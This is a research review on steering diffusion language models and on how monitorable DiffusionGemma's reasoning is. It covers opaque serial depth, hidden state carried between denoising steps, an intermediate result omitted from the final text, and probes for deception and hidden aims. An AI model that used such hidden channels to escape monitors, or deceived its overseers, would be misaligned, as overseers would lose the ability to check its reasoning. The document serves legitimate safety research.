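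The researchers could not measure s_t or c_t directly, so they used feature growth in place of the ratio. This assumes that a model is easiest to influence while a feature is forming, which is plausible but unproven. Steering each part of generation separately would test this assumption. The derivation also assumes small edits, but the experiments used edits large enough to reduce fluency noticeably.

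The theory predicts that attributes whose features grow in a shorter burst should gain more from the adaptive schedule. The gains for the three attributes came in the predicted order in MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA, but not in Dream. However, Zhou and colleagues measured quality by fluency ratings in LLaDA, where perplexity was misleading, and by perplexity in the other three models. When fluency ratings are used for all four, only LLaDA follows the predicted order.

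### What the adaptive schedule gains

The researchers generated 200 texts at each of 20 steering strengths. Classifiers measured confidence that each text had the target attribute, and a language model rated each text's fluency from 1 to 5. The fluency ratings matched the human raters' consensus 73% of the time.

At matched confidence, adaptive steering gave better quality than uniform steering in 82.2% of comparisons. At the same α, its quality was equal or better in 97.5%, partly because the adaptive schedule never exceeds α and usually stays below it. At matched quality, adaptive steering gave higher confidence in only 46.7% of comparisons, possibly because confidence had often reached its ceiling under both schedules. This is good evidence that timing can reduce damage to the text, but not that it makes steering stronger.

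A simpler schedule, which steers at constant strength inside a chosen interval and not at all outside it, achieved some of the same benefit. Its quality was better than uniform steering's in 66.5% of comparisons at matched confidence, though adaptive steering beat it in 71.5%.

The adaptive schedule was also easier to tune. When the researchers used one strength for all seven combinations of attributes, average confidence fell by at most 1.2 percentage points in any model, compared with up to 9.2 for uniform steering. Adaptive steering also disturbed other attributes less. In MDLM, it shifted untargeted attributes by at most 33 points, while uniform steering shifted them by as much as 57.

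Even with the adaptive schedule, steering makes Dream much less fluent. Averaged over single attributes, fluency fell from 3.75 without steering to 2.21 with the adaptive schedule and 2.05 with the uniform one. Part of this drop comes from how the researchers chose the steering strength. They picked the one that gave the highest confidence while keeping perplexity below 100 and retaining at least half the original fluency, so they could accept a large loss of fluency for a small gain in confidence. Dream's late schedule may also contribute. If the sampler fills positions at an even rate, only a quarter of the words are still undecided when steering begins, so the whole attribute has to be expressed through those words.

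Steering several attributes at once is harder. Topic features differ two to three times as much between contrasting texts as sentiment features do, so equal strengths push topic too far. In Dream, average fluency fell to 1.34 when the researchers combined attributes, below the 1.69 for uniform steering. They then scaled each attribute by the strength it needed on its own, so if topic needs 4 and sentiment needs 8, topic gets half the strength of sentiment. This raised Dream's fluency by 0.70 without reducing confidence. *Learn and Steer*, a conference version of the work, reports up to 93% control over three attributes with generation quality preserved, but the earlier results for Dream don't support the claim about quality.

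### Steering towards a reference text

A fixed vector keeps pushing even after the text has acquired the attribute. Avrahami and Nachmani (2026), in *ILRR*, used a vector that shrinks as the text approaches its target. The user supplies a reference text with the desired quality, such as a cheerful review. At each step, the method masks the reference to the same degree as the unfinished text, runs both through the model, and applies

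h_x ← h_x + α · (A(h_y) − A(h_x))

Here h_x and h_y are the activations for the new text and the reference, and A averages each position with its neighbours. This suppresses details of individual words and keeps what neighbouring words have in common. If one entry of the average is 2 in the new text and 5 in the reference, a strength of 0.7 adds 2.1. Once the entry for the new text reaches 5, the edit adds nothing to it.

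Avrahami and Nachmani compared the method with sampling methods, which generate several candidates and favour high-scoring ones. The table shows the share of 50-token texts that a classifier judged to have the target attribute. Toxicity is a hard test because the models rarely write toxic text unprompted.

| Model | Target | ILRR | Best sampling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Positive sentiment | 100.0% | 69.4% |
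| LLaDA | Toxicity | 71.2% | 9.0% |
| MDLM | Positive sentiment | 65.2% | 37.4% |
| MDLM | Toxicity | 15.9% | 3.8% |

ILRR needed two model evaluations per step, half as many as the sampling methods. With 20 harmless references, it also reduced the share of toxic continuations from 40.9% to 8.0% on 791 especially toxic prompts, while choosing the best of four samples reduced it to 13.2%. These comparisons don't show whether a fixed steering vector, or putting the reference text in the prompt, would have worked as well.

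The method works best when the reference text makes sense. It succeeded 97.3% of the time with the original references, 61.3% when the researchers shuffled all the words, and 37.3% with grammatical gibberish. It therefore transfers more than a set of cheerful words. The outputs shared few four-word sequences with the references.

Steering worked better at early denoising steps than at late ones, which is consistent with sentiment features growing early in LLaDA and MDLM. Edits to image content also work better at early steps. Steering middle and late layers worked better than steering early layers.

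For 512-token texts with references of about 60 tokens, the researchers stretched the reference's signal over the longer text and varied its strength along the text in waves. With this method, 58.4% of MDLM's texts were positive, compared with 26.0% for the best sampling method. In a separate test, keeping the strength constant across positions succeeded more often than varying it in waves (72% against 50%) but raised perplexity from 82 to 142. Spreading the edit unevenly over positions therefore involves the same trade-off between success and perplexity as spreading it over steps.

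### Learning the direction and strength at each step

Factual accuracy is a harder target than sentiment, because the right correction depends on the question. In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACESTEER*, trained a small network to compute a new steering vector at every step. Because a diffusion language model predicts all the missing words at once, each step yields a complete draft answer. The network compares the previous draft with the current activations and outputs a vector ΔH_t for each position. A second network sets one strength γ_t for the step from the timestep and the model's uncertainty:

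H′_t = H_t + γ_t · ΔH_t

The researchers trained both networks on correct answers, with a penalty on large vectors, and left the language model's weights unchanged. The first step has no previous draft, so it is not steered.

They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by refusing to answer.

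| Method | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.31 | 34.67 |
| Examples in the prompt | 35.84 | 29.00 |
| Mean-difference vector | 42.21 | 40.35 |
| TRACESTEER | 51.25 | 48.65 |

TRACESTEER raised LLaDA's share of truthful answers from 49.2% to 57.4%. Most of the percentages are multiples of 1/122, which suggests the test had 122 questions. If so, LLaDA answered 60 truthfully without steering, 61 with the mean-difference vector and 70 with TRACESTEER, while Dream answered 60, 66 and 71. TRACESTEER's advantage over the mean-difference vector would then be nine questions for LLaDA and five for Dream. The improvement was larger on multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, where LLaDA's accuracy rose from 22.1% to 43.4%.

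The timing and strength of steering both affected the results. With a fixed strength, LLaDA's share of truthful answers fell to 45.9%, below that of the unsteered model. Without the penalty on large vectors, it fell to 11.5%.

Networks trained only on TruthfulQA also improved both models on five other benchmarks, so they learned more than answers to particular questions. In a separate comparison, TRACESTEER raised LLaDA's accuracy on MMLU from 63.9% to 95.1%. However, examples in the prompt raised it to 85.2% without steering, far above LLaDA's published score of 65.9, so the sampled questions are probably not representative of the full benchmark.

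TRACESTEER is more like training an added module than finding a direction in the model. Its success shows that editing activations can make answers more accurate, but not that LLaDA or Dream has a single direction for truth.

### SAE features, simple vectors or a prompt?

Zhou and colleagues provide the fullest comparison of the three approaches. The table gives averages over single attributes, and the SAE feature results use the adaptive schedule. MDLM and SEDD generated text without a prompt, so they have no prompting result.

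| Model | Measure | No steering | SAE features | Mean-difference vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | Confidence | 34.2% | 89.1% | 69.9% | – |
| MDLM | Fluency | 2.32 | 2.15 | 1.34 | – |
| SEDD | Confidence | 33.4% | 89.1% | 97.1% | – |
| SEDD | Fluency | 2.23 | 2.17 | 2.12 | – |
| LLaDA | Confidence | 35.1% | 84.8% | 52.8% | 63.6% |
| LLaDA | Fluency | 3.56 | 2.97 | 3.41 | 3.15 |
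| Dream | Confidence | 30.8% | 98.8% | 95.5% | 54.1% |
| Dream | Fluency | 3.75 | 2.21 | 2.96 | 3.57 |

SAE features were clearly better in MDLM, where the mean-difference vector ruined the text. In Dream, the vector scored 3.3 points lower on confidence than the SAE features but kept much more fluency, so it is the better choice for most purposes. In SEDD, the vector gave more control at nearly the same fluency. In LLaDA, it barely changed fluency, which suggests that the tested strengths may have been too low for it.

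The SAE results in the table also benefit from the better timing of the adaptive schedule. With uniform steering, SAE features reached 97.7% confidence in SEDD at a fluency of 2.00, worse than the vector's 2.12 at almost the same confidence. SAE steering adds a vector built from selected features, so the adaptive schedule should also work with a mean-difference vector. Testing that combination would separate the benefit of the features from that of the timing.

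Prompting preserved Dream's fluency almost completely but gave much less control than SAE features in both models. This differs from *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, which found that a direct instruction in the system prompt still beat SAE steering in an autoregressive Llama model. The type of model may not be the reason, because the researchers could choose among 20 strengths for SAE features, while a prompt has no comparable setting, and the two experiments had different targets. On TruthfulQA, examples in the prompt lowered the score for written answers in both diffusion models but did slightly better than the mean-difference vector on the multiple-choice questions.

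## Is a diffusion language model's reasoning harder to monitor?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A person or another model can check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. A diffusion language model does part of its work between denoising steps, so someone who reads only the finished text can't see that part. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (June 2026), Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that monitors could infer about as much from DiffusionGemma's text as from the text of Gemma 4, the autoregressive model it came from. They also found cases in which a step of the reasoning disappears before the text is finished.

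### From Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma

Google released DiffusionGemma on 10 June 2026, and *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) advertised text generation up to four times as fast. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the developers started from the weights of Gemma 4 26B A4B, which uses 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token. They retrained it to denoise text, using less than 10% as many tokens as the original training, then used reinforcement learning to improve its answers and reduce the number of denoising steps. The added speed comes with some loss of accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DiffusionGemma scores 73.2 and Gemma 4 scores 82.3.

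DiffusionGemma writes blocks of 256 tokens, called canvases, from left to right, and works on the tokens within each canvas in parallel. Each canvas starts as random tokens, and every position can attend to every other. The sampler allows up to 48 denoising steps but stops after about 12 on average. At each step, it keeps the tokens whose predictions are least uncertain and replaces the rest with new random ones. A token kept at one step can still change at the next. Once a canvas is finished, its text can no longer change, and the model reads it as part of the prompt for the next canvas.

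Two things pass from one step to the next: the 256 tokens and 256 self-conditioning vectors, one for each position. If p is the list of word probabilities at a position, and W_E is the matrix that holds an embedding vector for each word in the vocabulary, the self-conditioning vector is

s = p · W_E

Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "blue" 0.4, and their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The probability-weighted average of the embeddings is then the vector (0.6, 0.4). The canvas may show only "red", but the vector carries information about both words to the next step. A small network processes this vector, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the token at that position. LLaDA and Dream pass only tokens between steps, so they don't carry over this extra information.

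### How much hidden reasoning is possible?

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes opaque serial depth as a measure of how much reasoning a model could do without showing it. This depth is the length of the longest chain of operations the model can perform without passing through a state people can read. Each operation takes at most two numbers, so adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds. For example, a neuron that multiplies four inputs by weights, adds the products and applies ReLU has a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. A thousand such neurons running in parallel also have a depth of 4, because the measure counts only operations that must happen in sequence.

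In an autoregressive model, a calculation too long for one forward pass has to go through the text, where a monitor can read it. In DiffusionGemma, such a calculation could instead go through the self-conditioning vectors for all the steps of a canvas. Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds for both models with a context of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
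|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between steps are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes that the model takes all 48 steps. It usually takes 12 to 16, which would make the depth about a third as large. The ratio of 28.6 is approximate because the program that calculated the bounds counts a sorting operation that adds no real depth. The theoretical formulas give a ratio closer to the number of steps.

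A model with a large depth has room for long hidden calculations but doesn't necessarily perform any. Whether a diffusion language model's reasoning is harder to monitor depends almost entirely on whether people can read the self-conditioning vectors.

### Reducing the vectors to a few words

Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the vectors and checked whether the model still worked. At every position and step, they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other tokens. Suppose the model gives "red" 0.60, "blue" 0.30 and "green" 0.02, and divides the other 0.08 among thousands of tokens. If the cut-off is 0.03, "red" and "blue" keep their probabilities, and every other token gets an equal share of the remaining 0.10.

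The researchers ran this restricted model on benchmarks for coding, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. It matched the unmodified model when they kept either the top 8 tokens at each position or all tokens with a probability above 0.03. The method is a form of logit lens that reads the model's final predictions rather than its middle layers, where the researchers had trouble getting the lens to work well.

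Keeping a few tokens helps a monitor only if those tokens mean something. The researchers therefore generated answers to 800 real user prompts and compared the tokens that survived the restriction with the finished text. They counted a token as explained in any of four cases:

- It was the final token at that position.
- It was the final token at a position up to ten places away.
- It was similar in meaning to the final token at that position.
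- It was similar in meaning to a final token nearby.

Even at the first steps, more than 85% of the tokens that remained after the 0.03 cut-off were explained. The vectors therefore mostly carry predictions of the text the model is about to write.

The top-8 rule gave less reassuring results, especially at late steps, when the model is often almost certain of one token and the other seven are unlikely words with no clear connection to the text. These are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues could not rule out that they carry hidden information. The 0.03 cut-off is better evidence because it removes these tokens without hurting performance.

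Both rules leave two gaps. The surviving tokens keep their exact probabilities, which could carry information. The four categories are also broad enough that a comma or a word like "the" will often match something within ten places by chance.

A follow-up post, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, attributes most of the performance drop under tighter limits to the sampler, because the restricted model often got stuck repeating one token. With 96 steps instead of 48, and settings that keep fewer tokens at each step, the model performed well using only the most likely token at each position. On these benchmarks, it hardly needs the alternatives that the vectors carry.

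### What a monitor can infer from the text

Engels and colleagues then compared the two models on tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In each test, a monitor reads what the model wrote and tries to infer a fact about its behaviour.

- **Intervention tests** change the prompt, for example by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the model's answer, the monitor should be able to tell from the text.
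- **Process tests** use problems that can only be solved with certain known theorems, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model used one.
- **Outcome tests** use tasks in which a particular result reveals misbehaviour. In one, the model has to answer questions about a chart that the researchers have removed, so an answer that claims to describe the chart is a lie.

The score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 had similar scores.

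Only six of the twelve public datasets allowed a comparison. The researchers left out five intervention datasets because at least one model hardly reacted to the change in the prompt, and the only outcome dataset because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it. The results therefore cover hints, a user's stated opinion and the use of theorems, but not deception, which a safety monitor would most need to catch.

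DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought on every test. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains are generally easier to monitor, so the shorter ones should have lowered DiffusionGemma's scores. Engels and colleagues could not correct for this because developers cannot set the length of either model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning is the likely cause of the shorter chains, since the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* found that this stage cut the model's outputs to nearly half their previous length.

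A more serious problem is that DiffusionGemma writes its canvases in order, which makes its reasoning easier to monitor. On seven benchmarks in the technical report, the model wrote an average of 4,001 tokens, or about 16 canvases, when it reasoned before answering. Each canvas is complete before the next one starts, so a calculation of that length produces readable text about 15 times before the final canvas. A task that fits into one canvas produces no such intermediate text. Engels and colleagues did not test monitorability on such tasks, and they point out that future models may have canvases large enough for complex reasoning.

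### Readable states and an unclear algorithm

Even if people can read every intermediate state, they may not understand how the model gets from one to the next. Engels and colleagues say a model has variable transparency if people can understand snapshots of its state, and algorithmic transparency if they can use the snapshots to reconstruct how it reached its answer. In a canvas, unlike in autoregressive text, the last line may have determined the first, so the researchers followed individual answers step by step.

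#### Length before content

When asked for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis, the model settled the rough length of its answer after one step, while most of the words were still undecided. It predicted padding, the filler after the end of an answer, with almost complete certainty for every position beyond 55. The finished answer had 50 tokens.

If p_i is the predicted probability of padding at position i, the expected length is

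E[L] = Σ (1 − p_i)

For a canvas of four positions with padding probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 1, the expected length is 1 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0 = 2.3 tokens. When the researchers varied the number of sentences they asked for, the estimate was close to the final length after one step and almost exact after three.

#### An answer that changes after the reasoning

The researchers also asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told the model to give the answer before the reasoning. At step 4, its leading answer was 9, which would be right if 400 counted. Over the next three steps, the model filled in the reasoning further down the canvas, including the square roots of 400 and 800. It then changed the answer to 8, with much higher confidence.

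The technical report has a similar example, in which both models had to give the answer to a calculation before the steps. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the calculation, and then corrected its answer to −25. DiffusionGemma's leading answer changed from −1 to −15 to −25, but its finished text contains only the last of these. That text is better for a user but less informative for a monitor, because Gemma 4's visible mistake shows that its first answer came before the calculation.

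Sometimes the model did not correct an early wrong answer, often because replacing it would have meant moving all the text after it by one position.

Similarly, when writing code, the model often wrote the function's name and main loop first, then filled in the variables and comments that come before the loop. A monitor with access to the intermediate steps could see this order, but the finished program doesn't show it.

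#### Smeared tokens and sequences

Sometimes the model predicts that a word will appear but not where. When it wrote a function to check for balanced brackets, it gave "bracket" some probability at many neighbouring positions before placing the word. Engels and colleagues call this token smearing. They did not see it when the model continued a Collatz sequence, in which each number depends on the one before, so there was nothing to predict in advance.

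Whole sequences can be smeared too. At step 3 of the question about squares, the model gave roughly equal probability to a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with 12 the most likely two-digit answer. An extra digit shifts every later token by one place, so the canvas held two overlapping versions of the same text. By step 4, the model had settled on the one-digit version.

This matters for monitoring because a model could compare several lines of reasoning in the same way, and a reader would have to work out which tokens belong together. In the examples Engels and colleagues found, the two versions differed in spacing, not meaning.

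#### A number that never reaches the page

In the case that matters most for monitoring, the finished text omits a necessary step. The researchers asked DiffusionGemma to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence and to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position. In the ordinary Fibonacci sequence, 13 would become "1Gold", but the model would still need 13 to calculate 8 + 13 = 21. DiffusionGemma often solved the task by writing the 3, using it to work out the later terms, and then replacing it with "Gold".

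The 3 is an intermediate result that doesn't appear in the final text when DiffusionGemma succeeds. DiffusionGemma sometimes failed because the 3 stayed in place. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an autoregressive model, could not do the task without a chain of thought. A monitor could have seen the 3 in the canvases between denoising steps, but the monitorability tests used only the finished text.

With 12 steps per canvas, a monitor shown those canvases would have to read about 12 times as many tokens, even if the alternatives at each position were left out.

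#### How far from left to right?

These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the model works out of order. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, measured the order over 600 outputs. They compared the step at which the sampler first kept each token with the token's position in the text, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the order is strictly left to right and 0 if step and position are unrelated.

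| Kind of text | Kendall's τ | Tokens first kept per step |
|---|---|---|
| Programming exercises (MBPP) | 0.60 | 19.8 |
| Maths problems | 0.51 | 25.5 |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 12.6 |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 5.8 |
| Code completion (HumanEval) | 0.43 | 23.0 |
| JSON (structured data) | −0.04 | 8.5 |

DiffusionGemma has a moderate tendency to write left to right, except in JSON, where the fixed format lets it fill in positions in almost any order. On average, the sampler also dropped a previously kept token 7.5 times per output, so revision is common.

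The model's confidence could give monitors an additional signal, but only on some tasks. On maths problems, the model's confidence when it kept a token predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.75 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On factual questions, the AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance.

Engels and colleagues conclude in their summary, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, that DiffusionGemma is still less algorithmically transparent than comparable autoregressive models.

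### Do the vectors ever matter?

The benchmarks show that DiffusionGemma rarely needs the alternatives in its vectors. The follow-up post looked for exceptions and found a few.

In one prompt, the researchers asked the model to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. Without intervention, the model wrote G and J. The researchers then paused it partway through and raised the probability of H as the starting letter, while keeping G the most likely. One step later, the answer changed from J to K, which is three places after H, so the model had applied the rule to H even though H was only its second choice. When they raised the probabilities of several letters at once, those of the matching answers all rose together more often than chance would predict. The same test failed for multiplication and absolute values, so this parallel calculation may be limited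 to simple shifts.

This experiment altered the model's vectors, but another prompt gave evidence of what the model does by itself. Asked for a palindrome made of whole words, the model first settled on "All leaves fall when leaves fall all." A few steps later, it switched to "All for one and one for all." The second phrase had been gaining probability while the first was still more probable. When the researchers removed the second phrase's words from the vectors early enough, the model did not switch.

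Engels and colleagues suspected that the model could hold two sequences with different meanings at once, but found no convincing example. The palindrome appears to be one. In both cases, though, the vectors held mixtures of ordinary words that the researchers could read. The post reports no complex calculation in a form people could not interpret.

The follow-up also found that the model's answers don't always depend on its written reasoning. When the researchers replaced part of the chain of thought with random tokens, the answers to easy problems usually stayed the same. The model had also often settled on those answers before finishing the reasoning. Answers to hard problems depended more on the reasoning and settled after it. For easy problems, the written reasoning may therefore be a justification that the model added after settling on an answer. Autoregressive models can also write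 reasoning that plays no part in their answers, so a comparison with Gemma 4 on the same problems would show whether diffusion makes this more common.

### Would the result hold for other models?

Engels and colleagues warn that their findings depend on how Google built and trained this model. A self-conditioning vector is always a weighted average of word embeddings, which pushes the information in it towards words. A model that passed its raw activations from step to step would have no such constraint. Heavy training that rewards correct outcomes could also make the vectors harder to read, because it would favour any information that helps the model succeed, whether or not people can understand it. The released model's vectors were still readable after one stage of reinforcement learning, but it is unknown whether they would remain so after much more.

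Sheffield, Westover and colleagues reject the lower depth figure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, written for the safety organisation Redwood Research in November 2026. They argue that a state should count as readable only if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable output at that point. Later changes also must not have added new kinds of output or taught the model to treat its output as another kind of data. LLaDA and Dream meet these conditions because only tokens pass between their steps. DiffusionGemma fails them because its vectors are not text, so Sheffield and colleagues class its depth as high.

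Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested two ways to decide whether a state is readable. Engels and colleagues used one, testing what people can learn from the state, while Sheffield and colleagues use the other, asking what training prepared it to express. The test is better evidence about DiffusionGemma because it examines the actual model. Asking about training is more useful for a model that does not exist yet, because a company can do it before paying for training. Sheffield and colleagues also doubt that reading a model's internal states can fully replace the chain of thought, and they expect such readings to work less well in larger models. Testing that prediction would require a series of models of different sizes.

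A model with low depth can still be hard to follow. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that diffusion models will reason less legibly than autoregressive ones, even when they pass only tokens, because they revise a whole block of text at once.

If the text did become uninformative, monitors could use activations instead. The follow-up post found that probes trained on Gemma 4 for 56 concepts mostly still worked on DiffusionGemma, as did steering vectors for 11 concepts. This transfer probably depends on DiffusionGemma having been converted from Gemma 4. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) provides more general support. It compared ways of monitoring models that reason in continuous vectors instead of words. A probe on the activations at the answer tokens was the most consistent method across tasks, and it could detect when a model had relied on a hint.

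## Does success at steering images overstate what interpretability can do for safety?

Success at steering images probably does overstate what interpretability can do about the traits that worry safety researchers most, such as deception and hidden aims. Researchers can see at once whether an edit to an image worked, so they can try many features and keep the ones that look right. They cannot check for deception or hidden aims this way. In language models, where checks are harder, methods that looked good in selected examples have often performed worse than simpler ones. Images are still useful for testing a method against a known answer, but passing that test is little evidence that the method will work on traits nobody can see.

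### What a successful edit shows

Suppose a researcher strengthens a feature labelled "smile" and the face in the picture smiles. People might take this as support for any of three claims:

- The edit changed the output.
- The stated mechanism caused the change, meaning that the model itself uses this feature to make people smile.
- The method would find a trait that nobody could see in the output.

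A steered image shows only whether the output changed. A large edit can push a network into states it never reaches on its own, and a concept slider can create a control the model never had. To test the mechanism, researchers have to remove the feature at its normal strength and rule out other ways the model could have produced the same result. To test whether the method can find unknown traits, they need a model with a trait that only someone else knows about.

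Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, gives an example of a trait that a model's output may not reveal. A language model might report the answer it has worked out, or the answer it expects a person to believe. The text is the same whenever the two agree, so it can be very hard to collect examples that separate them. Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in such cases. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are more pessimistic. They argue that methods for reading beliefs or intentions off a model's internals are too fragile, and that interpretability has to start from behaviour. Hidden aims are hard to detect with their approach too, because the behaviour that would reveal them may be rare.

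Generated images are also poor evidence that a model has lost an ability. A concept that an edit appears to have removed can persist in the model and reappear under other prompts or after further training.

### How selection inflates success

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher tests 2,000 candidate features, of which 5% are real, meaning they do what their labels say. A visual test passes 90% of the real features (its sensitivity) and 5% of the others (its false positive rate). A test that requires a harder judgement, such as whether a text is deceptive, passes 60% of the real features and 30% of the others.

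| | Visual test | Harder judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Real features that pass, out of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Other features that pass, out of 1,900 | 95 | 570 |
| Share of passing features that are real | 49% | 9.5% |

In general, if a share p of the candidates are real, the sensitivity is s and the false positive rate is f, the share of passing features that are real is

p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Even the visual test passes slightly more false features than real ones, because false features are far more common to begin with. A gallery of the best 20 edits would not show this. With the harder judgement, more than nine in ten of the features that pass are false.

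Requiring a feature to pass the harder judgement in four independent rounds would raise the share to 46%, but only about 13 of the 100 real features would pass all four. Rounds that use the same model and the same judge are not independent, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

The result depends heavily on the share of candidates that are real. If half of them were, 95% of the features that pass the visual test would be real, as would 67% of those that pass the harder judgement. Nobody knows this share for either kind of model, but it is likely to be low when a researcher searches tens of thousands of features for one hidden aim.

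### Steering against a prompt

The most systematic comparison of steering methods for language models is less favorable to steering than the image results. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested two of Google's Gemma 2 models at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer taken from published labels of SAE features. Each method had to make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero.

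The researchers also measured how well each method detected a concept in a text, using AUROC.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
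| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

By this score, a prompt steered the models more than five times as well as an SAE feature. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature greatly improved detection but not steering, and the linear probe was among the best at detection and the worst at steering. A safety monitor may therefore be able to use a direction to detect a concept even when steering along that direction would not correct the model's behaviour.

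Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels, which often describe single words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation by relabelling features with the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts. They kept the 50 best matches between features and tags and chose a steering strength for each. The SAE features then came close to LoRA but still trailed prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also consider the prompt baseline somewhat unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions.

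Their result shows that some SAE features steer well. But their procedure selects the concepts for which the SAE has a good feature and filters out features that seem unlikely to affect the output. Someone who needs to suppress deception cannot swap it for a concept that the SAE captures better.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried SAEs on a task closer to safety, recognising harmful user requests. They disguised some of the requests with jailbreaks, wordings meant to get round a model's refusals, then trained classifiers on one set of requests and jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to perform best on the new data, because a classifier with few features is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

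A linear probe on the ordinary activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE feature did worse, even after the team trained the SAEs further on chat conversations. Classifiers that used several SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar data, but their accuracy fell more than the probe's on the new data.

The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the training data. Only the harmless requests included questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating them from the harmful ones. Smith and colleagues removed such differences, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what the SAEs contributed.

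In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods matched SAEs even for this use. The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

After these and other negative results, the Google DeepMind team turned to other research, but predicted that SAEs would still be useful in some situations. It listed unlearning in diffusion models, the task SAeUron performs, among the few encouraging signs. So one of the better cases for SAEs comes from image generation, where success is easy to see.

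Marks objected that detecting harmful requests was a poor test of SAEs. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not make a better classifier, because the best classifier could depend on many concepts at once. This is a fair defence of SAEs as a description of the network, but it doesn't make them more useful for the task. Marks also argued that a probe used only as a classifier should not count as interpretability. If so, the probe's success counts against the whole field. The test leaves open the cases that Marks considers most valuable, because a linear probe needs labelled examples, which were available for harmful requests but may not be for a hidden aim.

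### Labels that mislead

Researchers usually judge an SAE by whether its features have clear descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this standard distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one. They replaced the weights of the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on both versions and had a language model describe the features and score the descriptions.

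The random and trained networks often had similar scores, especially in the larger models. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding. A random network can therefore preserve enough of its input text's structure to produce features with clear descriptions. The features still differed in a way the scores did not measure. In the random networks, they mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while in the trained networks they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Researchers could run the same control on an image model by randomising its weights.

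In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions so they could count how many an SAE recovered. When some directions appeared much more often than others, as features do in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mainly the most frequent ones, and the best recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, and an SAE is most likely to miss rare traits.

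The same researchers also trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. The mildest restriction let each feature's direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves room to learn a good deal, so "random" is too strong a word for it. Still, if such different SAEs get nearly the same scores, we cannot use the scores to tell which of them has found the model's own features.

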